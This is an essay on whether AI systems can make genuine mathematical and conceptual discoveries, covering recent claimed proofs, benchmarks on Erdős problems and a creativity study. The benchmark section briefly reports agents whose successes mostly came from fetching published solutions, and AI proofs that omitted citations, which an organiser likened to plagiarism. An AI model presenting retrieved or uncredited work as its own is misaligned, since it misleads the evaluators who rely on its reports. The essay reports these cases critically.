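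Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, thinks AI systems can make discoveries only if they test their output. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that a generative model's output can be good or new but is usually not both. Sutton says discovery requires a system to produce different candidates, test them and keep what works. An ordinary generative model produces candidates but cannot identify the valuable ones. His examples of systems that do test their output are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and the coding agent Claude Code.

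### Replies to the argument

The sine example also shows why the second premise is wrong. Fitting a wave instead of a parabola to the same three points gives the right answer at 360 degrees. A model's reliability far from its training examples depends on whether it has learned the rule that produced them. Small networks trained on clock arithmetic learned a rule that worked for sums that weren't in their training data.

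Interpolation is also hard to define for data with many features. With one feature, it means answering for a point between the smallest and largest examples. Given 1,000 random examples, a new point falls in that range 99.8% of the time. With 1,000 independent features, the chance that a new point falls within the range on all of them is about 14%, and with 10,000 features it is about one in 500 million. By this definition, nearly every test of a language model requires extrapolation, including the tests it passes.

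A defender of the argument can reply that real text varies in far fewer ways than it has features, so distance should be measured within the model's own representation of the text. That is reasonable, but then nobody can say what lies outside the data without knowing what the model has learned. The argument can't be used to make predictions if people decide that a problem was outside the data only after the model has failed on it.

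Another answer to the argument is that search with a checker adds information that was not in the training data. A model with a 10% chance of getting each of ten steps right would need about ten billion attempts to produce the whole solution. If a checker can confirm each step, the model can keep each correct step and move on, so it needs only about 100 tries in total. Training the model on the successful solutions can then make similar ones more likely.

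This works only if the checker can detect progress. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it leads towards the theorem. The search still needs a promising direction, which a model's training on existing mathematics may help to choose. A checker therefore makes new results possible, but judging whether the ideas in them are new requires examining the results themselves.

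### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs, and four points can form two such triangles sharing a side, which gives five. For large n, a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows.

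In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjectured bound on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The bound allows the number of such pairs per point to grow, but not as fast as a fixed power of n. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the company's announcement, explains that the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) of these pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The original proof gave no value for δ. If δ were 0.01, such an arrangement would have at least 10 pairs per point with 10^100 points and at least 100 with 10^200.

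The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the fractions. The tools were known, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that the paper would have merited acceptance by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), however, an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one. But most mathematicians believed the conjecture, so such experts had little reason to look.

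Both assessments fit a high-quality recombination. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products. If mathematicians find more such uses, they may come to regard the combination as a method of its own, as they did with Erdős's use of coin tosses.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another by polynomial formulas. If a map is locally invertible, then near any point you can work out the input from the output. The conjecture was that a polynomial map with this property everywhere must be invertible as a whole, so that no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample for lists of three numbers, found with Claude Fable. Writing u for 1 + xy, the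 map sends (x, y, z) to

(u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is −2 everywhere. Since it is never zero, the map is locally invertible. But (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the map by computer. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The conjecture is still open for pairs of numbers.

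In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the Fields medallist Terence Tao explains why brute force was unlikely to find this map. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients. The Jacobian determinant of a map of that degree could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, all of which must be zero.

Mathematicians later found an explanation in terms of known ideas. You can write the cubic polynomial (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which factor you set apart, so multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is a three-to-one map. But if the two factors share no root, a slight change in the product determines how each factor changes, so the map is locally invertible. The remaining step is to find a three-dimensional slice of this map whose inputs match ordinary three-dimensional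 space. One choice works, but Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

In Boden's scheme this looks like exploration, because the counterexample is a new object in a space that mathematicians had defined long before. But the explanation came afterwards, and Fable may have found the map another way. A neat explanation using known tools is therefore weak evidence of how a model found something.

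### A faster Fourier transform

A Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its component frequencies. The standard fast method divides a signal of n samples into two halves, transforms each and combines the results. It takes about log n rounds of roughly n operations each, or n log n in total, and for decades nobody found a method whose operation count grows more slowly. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that need very slightly fewer operations. In November it proved that, in the standard linear-circuit model, the number of operations needed is about n times the square root of log n. For about a million samples, leaving out constant factors, this would cut 21 million operations to 4.7 million.

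The result has two parts. Showing that the operation count is achievable takes only one circuit that achieves it, which a search could in principle find. Showing that no circuit can do better requires a proof about every possible circuit. We can't determine from operation counts or a lower bound whether the proofs needed a new concept, so it is hard to place this result on the scale from recombination to invention.

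### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that every zero of this function has real part 1/2, apart from known zeros at the negative even whole numbers. If true, it limits how far the count of primes can stray from a standard formula. For the first trillion whole numbers, the formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and is off by 38,262. The hypothesis would guarantee an error below about 1.1 million there, and a similar limit for numbers far too large to check.

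In November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof a day later. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. The argument also proves the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

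The proof draws on an old analogy between whole numbers and polynomials. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. One classic argument constructs a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point being counted. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a 20-fold zero at each point, there can be at most 50 points. This argument is hard to adapt to whole numbers because they have no obvious equivalent of repeated zeros.

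According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Alpöge steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the decisive step, replacing the repeated zeros with a long chain of theta lifts, a construction that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians. Both the analogy and theta lifts are old, so only the use of a chain of lifts for this purpose seems new. That could be a brilliant recombination or the start of a new method, as with Erdős's coin tosses.

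Specialists were not ready to decide. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their reactions. Tao said the proof would take time to digest. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understood it. The number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł objected that it does not explain why the hypothesis is true. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* says some Fields medallists are now beginning to understand it.

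### If the method was known, why had nobody used it?

It is hard to agree on what is new, as an argument about a smaller result shows. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results, including one on the permanent of a table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large tables, the permanent seems much harder to compute than the determinant. The AI proved that a circuit computing the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least on the order of n² log log n operations, improving on the best earlier bound of n².

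Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, called this result the most exciting of the ten in his blog post *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One reader objected in the comments that the proof merely applied a method from the 1980s, which any specialist would have tried first. Another said that applying it to the permanent took real work but was far from a breakthrough, and that the paper failed to credit the known techniques. Aaronson asked in reply why the bound had stayed at n² for decades if it was so easy. The first reader pointed out that the best-known research programme on the permanent had pursued a different measure of difficulty, so perhaps few people had tried.

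The same explanation could apply to the unit distance problem. A recombination of known methods can be hard to find even if it is easy to follow afterwards, because there are many methods and few people know any given pair. A model with broad knowledge has an advantage here, and it may also try approaches an expert would consider unpromising.

The results have since become harder to dismiss as small applications. One of the commenters did not see how the August proof could lead to VP ≠ VNP, a famous separation which implies that no circuit of manageable size can compute the permanent of a large matrix. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had proved the separation by late November. According to a Freedom Bunker report (2026), Aaronson wrote that month that old questions were now getting "straight-up answered", whereas earlier progress had come as a slow series of clues.

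So far, the clearest cases are recombinations or explorations. Schneier on Security observed in August that AI had found counterexamples and new uses for known techniques but had not built a substantial new theory. That was before the Fourier and Riemann proofs, and such judgements have dated quickly. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* describes how Daniel Litt, a mathematician and prominent sceptic, conceded a major bet about AI mathematics. Litt still saw kinds of research that models could not do, but expected them to do so soon.

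### How often do models succeed?

We can't infer how often models succeed from a list of famous solutions, because companies rarely report their failed attempts. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* calls its ten results a selection. The company put the cost at less than $2,000 per result, but Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If a model solved 3% of the problems it tried, a company could get ten solutions from about 330 attempts, for roughly $660,000.

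Adamczewski and Bloom designed their benchmark to count failed attempts as well as successes. Before the test, Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 open conjectures, including only those whose solution he thought would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

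Astra's 3% success rate is low compared with contest mathematics, where models now earn full marks. But nobody had solved any of these conjectures before, so unfamiliarity did not necessarily cause the failures. At $300 per attempt, the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000. With larger budgets, repeated attempts and other settings, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It disproved one conjecture in all six attempts and proved another in all four, but solved two others only once in three tries.

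The five solutions also give some idea of how much success depends on new concepts. One proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which concerns how many connections a network needs before it must contain every tree, or loop-free network, of a given size. The proof, which Bloom found surprisingly short, counts the same set of arrangements in two ways. This is a standard technique, so a known method was enough. For a problem about prime factors, Astra produced three distinct elementary proofs in four attempts, so it evidently was not following one stored argument.

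Other tests used different problems and rules, so their rates are not directly comparable.

| Problems | AI systems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 700 conjectures labelled open on Bloom's website | Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 4 or 5 new solutions |
| 353 formally stated Erdős problems | Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 9 |
| 68 important open Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 2 |
| 40 problems that people or AI had recently solved | Seven agents without web access | 0 to 7 per agent |
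| 10 research problems with unpublished human proofs | Four systems in the second round of First Proof | 7 by at least one system |

DeepMind reported progress on 13 of the 700 conjectures in the first row, but most of those were old solutions that it had found in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five apparently new solutions and eight old ones, while Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. The nine successes in the second row belonged to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

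The fourth row comes from *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which gave agents three hours per problem. No agent solved more than three of the 40 problems when it could stop whenever it chose. When the harness kept prompting agents to continue, GPT-6.1 Sol's total rose from two to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from zero to four, so part of the low success rate came from giving up early. With access to the live web, the best agent solved 27, but across all agents, 167 of the 181 successes with web access came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. The study did not include the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

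The success rate in the last row may be high because the problems were easier, since each had a short proof that its contributor had already found. Expert referees also judged novelty and citations in that test. Missing citations make a recombination look more original than it is, and one of the organisers told Scientific American that many were missing. The organiser added that people might call this plagiarism in a human author.

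Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains about 50 problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch gives each model four runs per problem, with up to a million tokens of output in each (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and that three models could then solve the same problem at least some of the time in Epoch's own tests. Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so even a perfect solver might score only 60%. Since September 2026, Epoch's *open problems* page has separately labeled solutions that a person and an AI reached together. The Riemann proof would fall in that category and shouldn't count as a success for a model working alone.

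### Inventing concepts on request

Combinational creativity can be tested with everyday ideas, which more people can judge than a proof about theta lifts. The Kombine study, by researchers from the University of Chicago, Princeton, the Santa Fe Institute and other institutions, compared 35 language models with 75 people. According to the Italian news site MeteoWeb, participants received two unrelated things, such as a blue whale and a mattress, and had to find a useful connection between them or invent a new concept from them.

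One answer was a drone that grooms whales, by analogy with the vacuum cleaners people use on mattresses. A mattress cover houses dust mites, which feed on flakes of skin, and a whale's skin houses barnacles, which feed on plankton.

| Task | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising associations | 59% | 22% |
| Analogies | 53% | Almost 33% |
| Blends of two concepts | 43% | Just under 13% |

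The models did better mainly because people rarely found a connection that was both valid and useful. But the judges were three language models, and even when all three agreed, their verdict matched human judgement in only about three-quarters of cases. The judges may have favoured the kind of answer that models tend to write. The researchers also accept that scientists and artists would probably have scored well above these 75 people.

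About one invented concept in five shared at least two properties with a concept that another model had produced from the same starting point. This overlap was more than twice as common between models from the same company as between models from different companies, which suggests that shared training data or methods narrow the range of ideas.

But the figure of one in five partly reflects the number of models. If each model produced one concept per item, and any two concepts had only a 0.65% chance of matching, a concept would match at least one of the 34 others about 20% of the time. Human inventors also converge when they know the same things, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Convergence is therefore a reason for caution about relying on many similar models for variety, but it is much weaker evidence that any one of them is copying. Kombine did not test whether people and models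 working together would produce a wider range of ideas than models alone.
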